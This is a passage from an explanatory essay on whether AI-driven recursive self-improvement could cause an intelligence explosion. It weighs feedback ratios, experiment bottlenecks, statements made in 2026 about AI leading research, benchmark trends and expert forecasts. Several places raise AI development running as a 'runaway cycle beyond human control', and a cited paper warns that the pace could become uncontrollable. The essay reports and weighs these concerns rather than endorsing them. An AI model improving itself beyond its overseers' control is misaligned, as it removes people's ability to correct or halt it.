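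These ratios matter because AI research could produce more researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of improving AI software, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of these systems. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. One doubling of efficiency then leads to r more, then r², and so on, as in the table. The process fades if r is below one and accelerates if it is above one.

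A ratio of five would produce an explosion and a ratio of one third would not, but neither figure was measured for AI software. A team at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the ratio was somewhat below one for the chess program Stockfish and somewhat above one for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that the process would accelerate. But the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't show that it wouldn't, because ideas also got harder to find throughout the history of the computer chip.

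### Bottlenecks

The calculation assumed that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. They would also need to run experiments, and an experiment on a large model occupies expensive processors for days or months. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, then speeding up the rest k times makes the whole process

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. Suppose that experiments take up 20% of the time and AI does everything else 100 times as fast. Research then goes about 4.8 times as fast, and even with infinitely fast AI it could never go more than five times as fast.

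A defender of the explosion could reply that the 20% isn't fixed, because researchers with unlimited time to think would design smaller and more informative experiments, or predict results without running them. They could do this only up to a point. Pinker's remark about observation applies more strongly here, because a machine can't deduce facts that its data leave out and must wait for new observations. Even a fivefold increase, though, would bring five years' progress in one year. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that machines would go from human level to far beyond it in a week, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would do so in twenty years.

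### Has the loop begun to sustain itself?

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research that people could start to look for signs of AI improving itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, agrees that AI is advancing unusually fast but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control.

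These statements are compatible. Machines that help improve machines form a feedback loop even if each gain is half the last, so Amodei can be right that the loop exists even if nobody knows whether it will accelerate. He also has a commercial interest in people believing his company's products are powerful, though he was arguing for a slower pace when he wrote this.

Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. That may seem odd when Claude led 26% of the company's measured research work by August. But suppose that Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before. The work would take 74% of the original time, so it would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the total time. (Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher. And a share of the tasks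 isn't necessarily a share of the time.)

A strong feedback effect should also make the best models improve faster and faster. Epoch AI's index shows little sign of that. Progress sped up in 2024, but the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5 is equivalent to about 16 points a year. This is evidence against a large effect so far, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because developers began work on the models of September 2026 before AI was leading much of the research. Research could also be speeding up despite a steady rise in scores, if each additional point takes more work than the last.

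Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. If agents were rapidly becoming better researchers, these results should improve first. But here too, OpenAI's staff may have been choosing harder tasks as the agents improved.

By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers warned in a September 2026 paper that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable. According to Exame, a Brazilian magazine, the paper includes tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations estimate when machines might be able to do the research if the trend continues, but not how much improvement that research would produce, which is what Chollet and Thorstad dispute.

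A better test would hold computing power and human staff fixed, let AI do more of the work, and measure whether the gains from one model to the next were growing. AI companies have been increasing computing power, staff, and AI's share of the work together, so even a clear acceleration would be hard to attribute to AI's share of the work.

### Forecasts and their record

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and skilled amateur forecasters' was 2047. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on AI, asked more directly in 2022 what would happen after machines matched people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within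 two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. Such views are not very stable. In the next survey, a year later, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier, at 2047. Enthusiasts have long predicted dates that proved too early. Good did, and so did Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Six weeks before 2027 began, Pinker (2026) pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, gave 2027 as the single most likely year, though he noted that its writers' median dates were somewhat later. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker calls Alexander's odds of human extinction "moods with decimal points". But sceptics have predicted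 badly too. In 2023 language models still failed to work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Pinker doubted then that they would improve exponentially, but three years later one of them settled the Navier–Stokes problem.
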